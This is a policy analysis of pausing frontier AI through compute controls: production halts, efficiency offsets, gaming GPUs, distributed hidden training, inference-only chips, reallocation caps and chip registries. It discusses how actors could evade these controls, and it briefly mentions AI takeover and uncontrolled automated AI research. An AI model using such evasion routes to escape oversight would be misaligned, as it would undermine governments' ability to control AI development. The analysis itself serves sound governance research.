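Suppose governments banned frontier training for three years but let companies keep buying accelerators. If the stock of compute grew 3.3-fold a year, it would be 36 times its original size when the ban ended. If governments instead froze chip production at its starting rate, the stock would be about four times its original size. If production stopped completely and 9% of chips failed each year, the stock would shrink by a quarter.

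The model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) offers a way to estimate how this would affect research. In its main scenario, a laboratory spends half its compute on making AI more capable. The laboratory's compute doubles every six months, quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, and a certain stage of development would take 18 months if there were no pause.

Gan observes that a laboratory which starts a year late could follow the original schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half, because it would have four times as much in total. It could spend the rest on safety. But a laboratory released from a ban might go back to spending half on capability research. His equations then give:

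**2ᵀ = 2ᵖ + 2^1.5 − 1**

Here *p* is the length of the pause in years, and *T* is the number of years from the start of the pause until the laboratory completes the stage. A one-year pause increases *T* from 1.5 to 1.94, a delay of only about five months. After a three-year pause, the laboratory would complete the stage in under four months instead of the original 18.

If production had stopped as well, the laboratory would resume with no more compute than before. The stage would take about 22 months if new chips took seven months to arrive and compute then grew at its old rate. These figures depend on another group's judgements about future AI, so they are illustrations rather than forecasts. The difference between four months and 22 comes mostly from the growth of compute, which a production halt would prevent.

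Less compute than this might build up under a ban on use, since few companies would pay for chips they couldn't use. That objection is strong if the ban covers almost all AI work, but much weaker for the MIRI draft and similar proposals, which would let companies keep running existing models for customers. Fees from those customers would fund new accelerators, which could also train new models once the ban ended. A limit on annual production, which the MIRI draft allows but doesn't require, would reduce that risk.

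A production halt can also create an overhang of unused production capacity. During the halt, designers could improve their chips, and chipmakers could finish new fabs and fill them with machines. ASML's plans imply deliveries of almost 200 EUV machines in 2027 and 2028 combined, about five times the number roughly estimated to be needed for all of TSMC's 3 nm production. If those deliveries continued during a halt, output in the first year after it could far exceed output in the last year before it. To prevent this, negotiators would have to limit new fabs and equipment as well as accelerators.

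## Would fewer accelerators mean less usable AI compute?

A 90% cut in accelerators would remove 90% of the arithmetic they can do, but it might set AI development back by less than 90%, and only temporarily. Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation, and they could replace some of the missing accelerators with other hardware. A restriction could also be selective, since some chips run finished models well but train new ones poorly.

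### How soon better algorithms offset a cut

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability developers get from a given amount of computation. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *e* each year (a yearly rate here, not the mathematical constant), better algorithms make up for an *R*-fold cut after:

**offset time in years = ln R ÷ ln e**

Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, cites estimates that range from 3 to 60.

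| Cut in compute | Offset at 3 times a year | At 6 times a year | At 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 7 months |
| Hundredfold | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 13 months |
| Thousandfold | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 20 months |

The last row applies to the MIRI draft's threshold for undeclared hardware, which is 16 H100e. Running at half its peak speed for a year, a cluster of that size does about 5 × 10²³ operations, a thousandth of what xAI used to train Grok 4. With a threefold gain each year, after a little over six years the same size of cluster could train a model equal to Grok 4 within a year.

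A rate of 60 could hardly last, since after three years the same 16 H100e could match Grok 4's training run in under two days. Estimates that high probably apply to particular tasks or short periods, but even the low end of the range is fast enough to offset a large cut in computing power within a few years.

Koopmanschap and Barten suggest in *is a pause enforceable new paper out*, the announcement of their paper, that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size below which training runs are too small to police. In the extreme case Barnett describes, one consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model, and limits on compute would probably become unworkable.

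The formula compares compute after a cut with compute the day before it, so it is little help in estimating the effect of a freeze. If the stock of accelerators grows 3.3-fold a year and efficiency triples each year, developers' effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Freezing the stock would reduce that growth to threefold a year, so development would continue but much more slowly.

### Does efficiency research depend on compute?

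Researchers test new training methods by training models with them, so a cut in compute may also slow the search for better algorithms. If efficiency research follows Gan's model, where four times the compute doubles research speed, a tenfold cut would slow it by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Better algorithms would then take 6.6 years to offset the cut instead of 2.1 at the threefold rate, and 4.1 years instead of 1.3 at the sixfold rate.

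China offers some evidence for this effect, since its developers have much less compute than their American rivals. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans so closely. Followers can copy proven efficiency gains, train on the output of leading models and reuse specialised datasets. After a worldwide cut, there might be no well-supplied leader to copy. The estimate doesn't separate copied efficiency gains from the other benefits of following, so it can't show how much efficiency research would slow.

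DeepSeek-V3 is evidence to the contrary, since DeepSeek trained it with less than a hundredth of the computation used to train Grok 4. A shortage of chips may have led DeepSeek to use computation more efficiently, although it too could build on other laboratories' work. Barnett also warns that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress without large new training runs.

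I don't think we can tell from this evidence how much a cut would slow efficiency research. The form of the restriction probably matters more than the exact exponent. A production halt would leave laboratories with roughly the compute they have now, so they could keep experimenting at about today's pace. Only decommissioning or a limit on use would reduce the compute they have for experiments.

Barnett thinks governments would probably need to restrict some research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly, which is conceivable because few people can currently advance frontier AI. But researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and a government that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres would probably keep them out of secret laboratories too.

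Developers can also get more from an existing model by using more compute when they run it, for example by having it reason for longer or by generating many answers and picking the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP can reach frontier-level performance this way. A ceiling on training compute would not prevent this, but a cut in accelerators would limit it, because the extra computation also needs chips.

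### Gaming GPUs and older chips

The estimate of 20 million H100e leaves out gaming GPUs, which do the same kind of arithmetic as data-centre accelerators. According to Nvidia's specifications, an RTX 4090, its fastest gaming card from late 2022 to early 2025, performs about 660 trillion 8-bit operations a second, a third of an H100's rate. The card cost about $1,600 at launch, or $4,800 per H100e, while an H100 cost $25,000 or more.

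Nvidia's accounts allow a rough estimate of gaming capacity. In fiscal year 2025, Nvidia earned about $102 billion from data-centre computing, and data centres brought in about 88% of its total revenue. Everything else it sold, mostly gaming GPUs, therefore earned at least $14 billion. If gaming accounted for $10 billion to $14 billion, and other cards matched the RTX 4090's speed per dollar, that year's gaming GPUs had a combined capacity of 2.1 to 2.9 million H100e. Nvidia sold about 3.6 million H100e of data-centre chips that year.

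The true figure for gaming could be higher, because Nvidia receives only part of a card's shop price. The estimate also depends heavily on one card's price, so shipment figures for each model could change it a lot. Still, gaming GPUs clearly provide too much arithmetic to ignore. Their relative importance has probably fallen since then, because companies bought about 13 million H100e of accelerators in 2025.

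Limited memory reduces this capacity less than one might expect. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory and an H100 has 80 GB, but three RTX 4090s, which provide about one H100e, have 72 GB together. However, developers have to divide a model among three times as many devices. According to Barnett, the weights (internal parameters) of the top open models take up about 1,000 GB. Just storing them would take 42 RTX 4090s, 13 H100s or four of Nvidia's B300s, and training needs several times more memory than storage.

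Those devices then have to exchange data constantly. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that during training every GPU must share its results with every other GPU before the next step can begin, so tens of thousands of them have to communicate as one system. RTX 4090s lack the fast direct links that Nvidia builds into its data-centre GPUs, so they would spend much of a large training run waiting for data. They could still run smaller models or fine-tune them.

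Smugglers evidently find buyers for gaming GPUs. *5G CATS* (2026) describes a US indictment, made public with an arrest on 1 October 2026, over more than $300 million of servers allegedly sent to China through Malaysia and Singapore. The servers contained RTX 4090s and 5090s as well as A100s and H100s. The description doesn't include the share of each chip or how the buyers used them.

Forty-eight RTX 4090 gaming cards would provide computing power equivalent to 16 H100s, the level at which the MIRI draft requires registration. They would have cost about $77,000 at the launch price, compared with at least $400,000 for 16 H100s. A restriction that covered only data-centre products would therefore leave a cheap way to build small clusters, though the largest training runs would be much harder to move to gaming cards.

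Chipmakers could also get around a narrow restriction by using older manufacturing processes. TSMC made Nvidia's A100 on a 7 nm process, and each A100 provides a little under a third of an H100e. If a halt covered only 3 nm and 5 nm processors, a 7 nm plant could match the lost output by making about three times as many chips. Those chips would still need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, so halting either one would also affect production of A100-style chips.

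Ordinary processors are a much weaker substitute. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that Google's first TPU, announced in 2016, did 80 times as much inference per watt as processors of the time. At that ratio, replacing a 10-megawatt cluster of accelerators would take 800 megawatts of ordinary processors, which would be expensive and even harder to hide. The ratio is old and comes from one company's chip, but it is consistent with the general advantage of accelerators over ordinary processors.

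Less conventional hardware is further from practical use. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) rates chips that compute with light as very immature and says chips modelled on the brain cannot yet run the largest language models.

### Training across many sites

Developers can also divide a training run among several sites, each small enough to escape attention. Two clusters of 16 H100e running for a year could reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. Six such clusters could match DeepSeek-V3's training run, and about 1,000 could match Grok 4's. Those 1,000 clusters would total 16,000 H100e, less than 0.1% of the stock at the end of 2025.

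These figures leave out the long delays in sending data between distant sites. Sending 1,000 GB of updates over an ordinary one-gigabit connection takes more than two hours, while a 400-gigabit data-centre link could do it in 20 seconds. Distributed training methods reduce these delays by letting each site work alone for many steps before it exchanges results. But the model usually learns less from each operation this way, so a real network of hidden clusters would need more hardware or more time than these figures suggest.

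Barnett suggests limiting the memory of undeclared clusters, which would make it hard to hold a large model at any one site. Governments could also lower the permitted cluster size, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, although a competent operator might disguise them. All these measures would work better with fewer chips in circulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists distributed training and efficiency gains among the main threats to controlling AI through hardware. The two make each other worse, because each efficiency gain reduces the number of sites a hidden run needs.

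### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions released a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause". Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which run finished models but are impractical for training. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan to Nautilus. They also wrote an op-ed with the economist Barry Eichengreen, published in English in Mint and in Spanish as *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*.

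Owners would phase out old chips as inference-only chips became available. Until then, inspectors would register the old chips and check that nobody used them for training. Holliday told Nautilus that the pause might last about ten years, with the United States and China both taking part. The op-ed adds that governments could keep some training-capable chips in internationally run "scientific preserves" for declared, transparent research.

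The hardwired pause is attractive because companies could keep selling AI services, and the capacity of those services could grow. A complete production halt would eventually leave them short of hardware. Krueger (2026) also argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that stopping AI requires governments to target the chips.

#### Can a chip run models without being able to train them?

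A chip runs a model, which is called inference, by passing data through the model's layers to produce an output. Training adds a second stage, in which the chip works backwards through the layers to find how each weight contributed to the error, then adjusts the weights. Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, so designers can't make a chip worse at the arithmetic for training without also making it worse at inference. To limit only training, they have to restrict something else, such as the order of operations, the ability to change weights or the links between chips.

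Scher and Thiergart say people could probably repurpose some of today's inference chips for training without much effort, and cite a blog post that shows this being done with Amazon's Inferentia. So they think future chips would have to be deliberately inefficient at training, which they rate as moderately feasible within one to four years. Some existing chips may already qualify because they can perform operations only in a fixed order, though a ban would give developers a strong reason to work around such limits.

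The most restrictive design builds the model into the chip. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes the HC1, a chip from the Toronto start-up Taalas that permanently encodes Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 8 billion weights. Taalas says the HC1 generates about 17,000 tokens (pieces of words) per second for each user, 74 times as many as an Nvidia H200, but nobody had published independent tests when AI Central wrote. The chip can also hold small add-on sets of weights that adjust the model's behaviour, which allows some fine-tuning. AMD bought Taalas in August 2026, according to a SiliconANGLE report cited in *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026).

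Hardwiring a much larger model would take a lot of silicon. The HC1 measures 815 mm², close to the largest area a lithography machine can print at once. At the same density, each copy of a model with a trillion weights would need 125 such chips, or about two full wafers. Each copy could serve many users, but someone would still have to show that a model split across that many chips runs well.

Hardwired chips are also useless once customers want a newer model. *Exstill* (2026) gives this as a reason to fix only the model's architecture and let owners load new weights. Eichengreen and his co-authors reply that a pause would remove the problem, because frontier models would stop changing. That seems right for chips with permanent weights. But a chip like Exstill's would not be a reliable barrier, since it could run any newly trained model with the same architecture.

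AI Central's *Tools For The Job* explains that the two phases of ordinary inference need different hardware. Processing the user's prompt takes intense parallel arithmetic, while the speed of generating the answer depends mainly on how fast the chip can read its memory. Nvidia and AMD now sell systems that use GPUs for the first phase and specialised chips for the second. An inference-only chip that processed prompts well would need much the same arithmetic units as a training chip, so the restrictions preventing its use for training would have to be hard to remove.

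Another approach would let factories keep making ordinary accelerators but limit how many can work together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that limits on the size of training clusters could prevent high-risk training while leaving smaller training jobs and inference unaffected. The limits would fail if someone broke the security enforcing them, and splitting training across several clusters would weaken them.

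#### Inference can help to build the next model

Even a chip that could run only inference could contribute to training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and then learns from its successes, and the attempts are inference. Developers could run these attempts on inference-only chips and reserve their remaining training-capable chips for updating the weights. Inference-only chips could also run AI systems that search for more efficient training methods.

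Holliday suggests that manufacturers could set the chips to run only approved models. This would stop a laboratory from running a secret new model on them, but a capable enough approved model could still help with research. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats restricting inference as a separate capacity that governments may need, partly to prevent uncontrolled automated AI research. Inference-only chips would protect less against such research if models were already more capable when the pause began.

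#### Production during the pause

If Scher and Thiergart's estimate is right, suitable chips might not be ready until one to four years after a pause began. Factories would then need about another year and a half, at the production rate implied for 2026, to replace the existing stock, perhaps 50 to 65 million H100e if the pause began at the end of that year. Training-capable chips could therefore remain in wide use for the first two and a half to five and a half years of a ten-year pause, and inspectors would have to control how owners used them during that time.

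Owners would also need a reason to give up their old accelerators. Even at the 9% annual failure rate used earlier as a cautious upper estimate, 39% would still work after ten years, so the phase-out would depend on officials collecting working chips. Eichengreen and his co-authors concede that countries might not sustain a pause without a sufficiently complete census of existing chips.

The choice of inference-only chip would also affect how quickly the pause could collapse. If the new chips used HBM and advanced packaging, TSMC and its suppliers would keep all their production lines running and could switch back to ordinary accelerators in about five months. The HC1 needs neither HBM nor advanced packaging, and TSMC makes it on an older 6 nm process. If hardwired chips like this could meet most of the demand for AI, governments could close the HBM and packaging lines without ending AI services,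 and a breakout would take much longer.

Fithian told Nautilus that verification would be easier because frontier training is so large. He estimates that OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, which would be hard to disguise as other work. He also says that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. But at the end of 2025, OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, while China had 1.1 million in official imports and Huawei chips, or about 1.8 million with the median estimate of smuggled chips.

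#### Would it last ten years?

Eichengreen and his co-authors say a pause could last ten years or longer, depending partly on how fast AI training becomes more efficient. Their argument depends mostly on that condition. If efficiency tripled every year for ten years, training a model like Astra would take about 59,000 times less compute, so two chips could do the work that took 100,000 in 2026.

If the pause slowed efficiency research by the factor of 3.2 from Gan's rule, the same run would still need around 3,000 chips after ten years. Inspectors would be much more likely to find 3,000 chips than two, but satellite images cannot reliably reveal a site that small. A ten-year pause therefore looks plausible only if governments also greatly slow efficiency research, or if they remove so many old chips that few people could assemble even a small cluster. The hardwired pause could help governments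 remove old chips by giving owners replacements.

### Reallocating compute instead of reducing it

Limits on how companies use their compute could take effect much sooner because they need no new kind of chip. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) propose that the US government require AI companies to use a minimum share of their compute for serving customers and another for transparent safety research. If those shares were 70% and 25%, for example, at most 5% would be left for everything else. They believe the government could impose such rules with almost no preparation.

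*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 18 November 2026) sets out a related plan. AI companies would log and classify every job on their chips and publish how they divide their compute, and an independent auditor would check the result. The companies would then shift compute from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a rapid acceleration in which AI systems improve AI themselves) by about a year.

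That estimate is plausible in scale. In their example, a company devotes 64% of its compute to capabilities research, so a 15% cap would cut this by a factor of 4.3. But the cap limits only the share of the company's total compute, which keeps growing. If the total grew 3.3-fold a year, capabilities compute would return to its original level after about 15 months, or 19 months at 2.5-fold growth. Better algorithms would shorten the delay, while slower research in the meantime would lengthen it.

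The plan also assumes that auditors can tell capabilities research from other work. Larsen and Dean define capabilities research broadly, as any computing that makes AI more capable, including experiments, data generation, training and the internal use of models to support these activities. They admit the definition has many edge cases and that they aren't very confident in any single detail. They think a one-year delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to arrange a more lasting solution.

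A cap on use would not necessarily reduce demand for chips. When AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, analysts told the Los Angeles Times (*Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, 2026) that existing models could continue to serve customers if companies paused development. One analyst, Joel Brookhart of SemiAnalysis, expected no material slowdown in growth. Continued demand for chips makes limits on use easier for the industry to accept, but it also increases the hardware available to anyone who breaks the agreement.

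*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) raises the objection that if compute keeps growing while rival countries comply with a pause, a secret project will need less time to catch up with the frozen frontier, even though it starts just as far behind. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year, a training run that would take a country's chips six months at the start of a pause would, a year later, take them less than two.

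Freezing the chip supply would remove that growth and make Larsen and Dean's cap keep limiting compute use for longer, because 15% of a fixed stock stays the same size. It would also slow cheating. A company that abandoned a cap on use could return its chips to capabilities research as soon as it rescheduled its jobs, while a company that needed new chips would have to wait seven to nine months for an idle plant to deliver them.

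## Which missing figures could change the answer?

None of the main official or industry statistics counts AI accelerators. They measure factory capacity, chip revenue and cross-border trade, and all of them combine accelerators with other products. Company accounts come closer, but they report money rather than the number of chips.

### What the public statistics record

| Statistic | Separates accelerators? | How often | Who can see it | China |
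|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMI fab forecasts | No, only broad types such as memory and logic | Quarterly | Subscribers; the public gets headline totals | Part of the world total, but reliant on what plants disclose |
| WSTS chip sales | No | Sales monthly, forecasts twice a year | Members; the public gets broad categories | Inside "Asia Pacific" in the forecasts |
| Company filings | Partly, in revenue | Quarterly | Everyone | Huawei is unlisted and gives no chip counts |
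| TSMC revenue | No | Quarterly | Everyone | Nothing on chips made by SMIC |
| Customs data | No | Monthly | Everyone | Declared trade only, not domestic output |

SEMI, the trade association for makers of chip equipment and materials, publishes the most detailed survey of factories, the *World Fab Forecast* (2026), which lists more than 1,600 fabs individually. According to SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook*, the association works from public filings, spending plans, production schedules and its own estimates. This method should work well for TSMC, but less well for a Chinese plant that publishes little.

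Even for TSMC, the survey would provide little information about accelerators. In June 2025, SEMI estimated that world capacity at 7 nm and below was 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 and would reach 1.4 million in 2028. The four largest accelerator designers used about 32,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025, less than 4% of 2024 capacity. Capacity also stays the same when a plant switches products, so a complete halt to accelerator production might not change the capacity figure at all.

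World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), an organisation of chip companies, measures sales. It gives its members full forecasts and publishes a condensed version, the *Semiconductor Industry Forecast*. *Global Semiconductor Market records exceptional growth in Q2 2026* (2026) reports that memory revenue in the first half of 2026 was 305% higher than a year earlier. Most of that increase must have come from higher prices, because chipmakers can't quadruple their factory capacity in a year. EMSNow, citing SEMI, gives memory capacity as 4.1 million wafers a month in 2026 and 4.2 million in 2027. Anyone who used revenue to estimate production would therefore badly overestimate it.

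WSTS's forecasts also give reason to be cautious about trend baselines. In late 2025, WSTS forecast chip sales of $975 billion for 2026. By the following spring, WSTS's *Recent News Release* (2026) had raised that forecast by 55%, to $1.51 trillion, even though WSTS's members know their own order books.

Company filings are the best of these sources, but they omit figures that matter for a restriction. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* explains that Nvidia and AMD report inventory in dollars, so analysts have to guess how many chips it contains. Epoch puts all the supply it cannot assign to the four main designers into a row called "Other", which combines other customers' purchases, stockpiles, idle capacity and error. In the last quarter of 2024, that row held about 38% of the world's HBM, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling before the export controls. Without those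 reports, outsiders could not have distinguished stockpiles from idle capacity.

The sales dates are also imprecise. Nvidia's financial quarters don't match calendar quarters, so Epoch AI assumes that sales run at a constant rate within each financial quarter. A sudden halt in the middle of a quarter would therefore look like a gradual decline.

TSMC reports revenue by manufacturing process and by use, but not by the two combined, so its accounts don't show how much 3 nm revenue comes from AI. The category closest to AI, high-performance computing, also includes processors for PCs and ordinary servers.

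#### One customs code

American importers declare some computer processing units under code 8471.50.0150. In July 2026, Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of a motherboard from China* assigned that code to a board with one combined processor and 32 GB of memory, for use in gaming, graphics or AI.

In a March ruling on Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, Customs and Border Protection (2026) cited the same code alongside 8471.41 and 8471.49. The GB300 NVL72 is a rack-sized AI server with 18 trays of four GPUs each. At 2.53 H100e per GPU, it has the capacity of about 182 H100s, more than 11 times the MIRI draft's threshold for registration. If an importer declared these servers under the motherboard's code, each server would count as one unit in the statistics.

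A search for that code would also miss some AI hardware. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of an External Graphics Processing Unit from Taiwan* (2025) classified a boxed RTX 5090, a gaming GPU sold partly for AI work, under 8473.30.5100. Countries share only the first six digits of these codes, so comparing two countries' records loses even more detail. Such comparisons can still reveal suspicious gaps, like the $3.2 billion difference between Chinese and Malaysian records of their server trade, but they can't show how many accelerators the shipments contained.

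### Testing five unknowns

To see which gaps matter, suppose governments halt accelerator production worldwide and spend three years removing every chip they can trace. The starting stock is the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. A tenfold cut is achievable if no more than 2 million H100e still work after three years. It is durable if, for another five years, working hardware stays below 2 million H100e and better algorithms don't make up for the cut.

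Except where a row changes an assumption, the results in the table assume that 5% of chips fail each year, 1 million H100e are untraced, China takes part, and HBM and packaging lines stay shut. All results except those for efficiency growth are measured in H100e still working.

| Unknown | Low | High | Test | Result at low | Result at high | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement rate | 1% a year | 9% a year | Achievable | 0.97m | 0.75m | No |
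| Untraced compute | 0.3m H100e | 4.5m H100e | Achievable | 0.26m | 3.9m | Yes, above 2.3m |
| Chinese output, if China stays outside | 0.16m H100e a year | 0.53m a year, doubling annually | Both | 1.3m after three years | 6.2m after three years | Yes, above about 0.4m a year |
| Convertible capacity, if HBM and packaging lines reopen | 1% of a year's 3 nm phone wafers | 25% | Durable | 1.1m | 6.8m | Yes, above about 5% |
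| Efficiency growth | 1.42-fold a year | 6-fold a year | Durable | Cut offset after 6.6 years | Cut offset after 1.3 years | Yes, above 1.6-fold |

The retirement rate makes little difference because officials are removing the chips themselves. A plan without decommissioning would still fail, since 75% to 97% of the stock would still work after three years. The result would change only if nearly all accelerators wore out within three years, which the failure records don't support.

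Two estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ enough to change the answer. The US Commerce Department's figure converts to at most 160,000 H100e, while Epoch estimates 530,000. If the Commerce Department's figure is right and output stays flat, the plan meets its target without China, but at Epoch's figure it fails.

A newer figure supports the higher estimate. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion column by a former congressman, says Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. If each had the average capacity of the chips in Epoch's 2025 estimate, the total would be about 380,000 H100e in six months, roughly twice the tipping rate. But the column gives no source for the shipment figure and uses it to argue that export controls help Chinese suppliers.

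Governments could remove two of these unknowns through the terms of the agreement. Chinese output matters much less if China joins, and phone wafers are of little use without HBM and packaging. Efficiency growth is harder to control. The table's low value assumes that a shortage of compute slows this growth from its threefold yearly pace, as Gan's model implies. If efficiency kept tripling every year, it would offset the cut in 2.1 years and the plan would fail the durability test.

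#### Worked example: untraced compute

For the hardware cut itself, untraced compute matters most, because it can defeat the plan even if every government cooperates and every factory stays shut. The calculation takes three steps:

1. Owners hand over all the traced chips, which leaves an untraced amount *U*.
2. With 5% failing each year, 0.95³ or about 86% of *U* still works after three years.
3. The plan succeeds if 0.86 × *U* is no more than 2 million H100e, so *U* can be at most about 2.3 million.

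If a million H100e went untraced, as Koopmanschap and Barten roughly estimate, 0.86 million would still work and computing power would fall by about 96%. If all 4.5 million H100e that Epoch can't assign to a named company stayed hidden, 3.9 million would still work and the cut would be about 81%.

To succeed, inspectors would have to find 88% of all the compute ever sold, or prove that owners had scrapped it. Current data aren't good enough to show whether they had succeeded. If inspectors knew production only to within 10%, the missing amount in the earlier material-balance example could be anywhere from zero to 2.7 million H100e, a range that includes both success and failure.

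Delay makes an absolute target harder to reach. If the stock grows to between 50 and 65 million H100e by the end of 2026 and 5% of it is still untraced, 2.5 to 3.2 million H100e would be hidden. Between 2.1 and 2.8 million would still work three years later, so the plan would miss the 2 million limit even on the optimistic estimate. It would still achieve a 90% cut from the higher 2026 level.

### Who holds the missing figures

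Many of these figures exist but are confidential. Others would remain unknown even if every company opened its books.

| Missing figure | Who holds it | What would supply it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators shipped, by model | Chip designers and their suppliers | Serial-number registry | Confidential |
| Accelerator wafers and packages | TSMC and other packagers | Plant-level reports by product | Confidential |
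| HBM stacks, by customer | Memory makers | Plant-level reports by customer | Confidential |
| Huawei's output | Huawei, SMIC and probably the Chinese government | The same reports from Chinese plants | Confidential |
| Chips in use, failed or scrapped | Each cloud company, for its own machines | Decommissioning records | Confidential in parts; nobody has added them up |
| Location of resold and smuggled chips | Nobody, as a whole | Transfer and location reports | Unmeasured |
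| Failure rates of modern chips after ten years | Nobody | Long-term records | Unmeasured |
| Efficiency growth after a large cut | Nobody | Research experiments | Unmeasured |

Governments can publish confidential data when they want to. On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released American export-licence records for AI chips. The records showed that between December 2025 and May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of more than 879,000 chips to Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell. Goel reports in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* that the committee used a law that lets it release such records when it decides that keeping them secret is against the national interest.

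Those records don't show how many chips China received. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the approved chips had shipped as of May. In July a Commerce official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. To measure deliveries, the committee would also need Nvidia's and AMD's shipping records.

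#### Registries and decommissioning records

A registry would track each chip from sale to destruction. Convergence Analysis' *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, written before the 2024 US election, proposes that manufacturers register high-end chips and that owners report every transfer. Registration by manufacturers looks easy because the US government would have to deal with only two or three companies. American arms-export rules already require similar transfer reports from American organisations, but Convergence Analysis found no precedent for requiring them when one foreign company sells to another.

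That gap includes resales abroad, where chips are most likely to disappear. The United States could threaten to cut off foreign companies that didn't report, but Convergence Analysis expects allies to object to such a broad rule. It also warns that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may not have enough money to run the system.

Factory reports would have to list products and customers as well as total wafers. A registry would also need evidence that chips were destroyed, such as the certificates in the MIRI draft. Inspectors could match the serial numbers of scrapped chips with those of chips the manufacturers had sold.

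Cloud companies already collect much of the remaining information for billing. Ansari lists accelerator types, the hours each customer uses and the power drawn, and considers these records usable now. The records cover only each provider's own machines, so they miss chips that companies run privately. Ansari also notes that the EU, the United States and the UK all rely on developers' own reports of training compute, with no independent technical way to check them.

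### Location reporting and the Chip Security Act

The US bill closest to a location registry is the Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447), which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. It would also require chipmakers to report credible information about diverted chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. As of 4 December 2026 it was not yet law, but congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century.

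The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The March version, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gave the department up to a year and let it choose the method, with "periodic on-site audits" as one option. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that owners could move chips before a scheduled visit. The objection seems sound, but random or short-notice inspections would largely solve this problem.

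Chips could also send signals that reveal their location. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says staff from Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the staff never put this in writing.

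Nvidia has since partly confirmed it. On 30 November 2026 the company said that foreign neoclouds, which rent out AI chips, would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on each server sends data to Nvidia's cloud service. On Blackwell and Rubin chips, it can also use cryptography to confirm that the hardware is genuine.

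The software covers just over 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is at most 1.4% of the 7 million Hoppers and Blackwells Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025. Nvidia has announced no deadline, and no penalties for customers who refuse the software.

Even full compliance with the act would not count all the world's AI chips. The March text covers chips when a company exports them, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. It would exclude chips that stay in the United States, where American cloud companies keep much of their compute, and those that Huawei makes for Chinese customers. A chip already abroad would be covered only if its owner moved or sold it.

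A separate bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, might help find chips that have already gone missing. The Senate passed it in May 2026 and sent it to the House. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* says that whistleblowers would receive 10% to 30% of the fines resulting from their information.

### What disclosure cannot supply

Some missing figures require new measurements. The H100 went on sale in 2022, so nobody yet knows what share will still work after ten years. Cloud companies could publish failure rates by age each year, but the figures for older chips would arrive long after governments had to decide.

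Inspectors also don't know how often monitoring would raise false alarms. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy in a cooperative setting, but researchers haven't systematically tested them against operators trying to disguise their work. No published study has measured the false-alarm rate of detecting training from power use. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a search of 10,000 innocent data centres would flag 500.

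The effect of scarcity on efficiency research may be the hardest to measure. A laboratory could test Gan's assumption about how compute affects research speed by giving similar research teams different amounts of compute and comparing the training methods they found. But teams working for a few months in a well-supplied industry could still copy ideas from everyone else.
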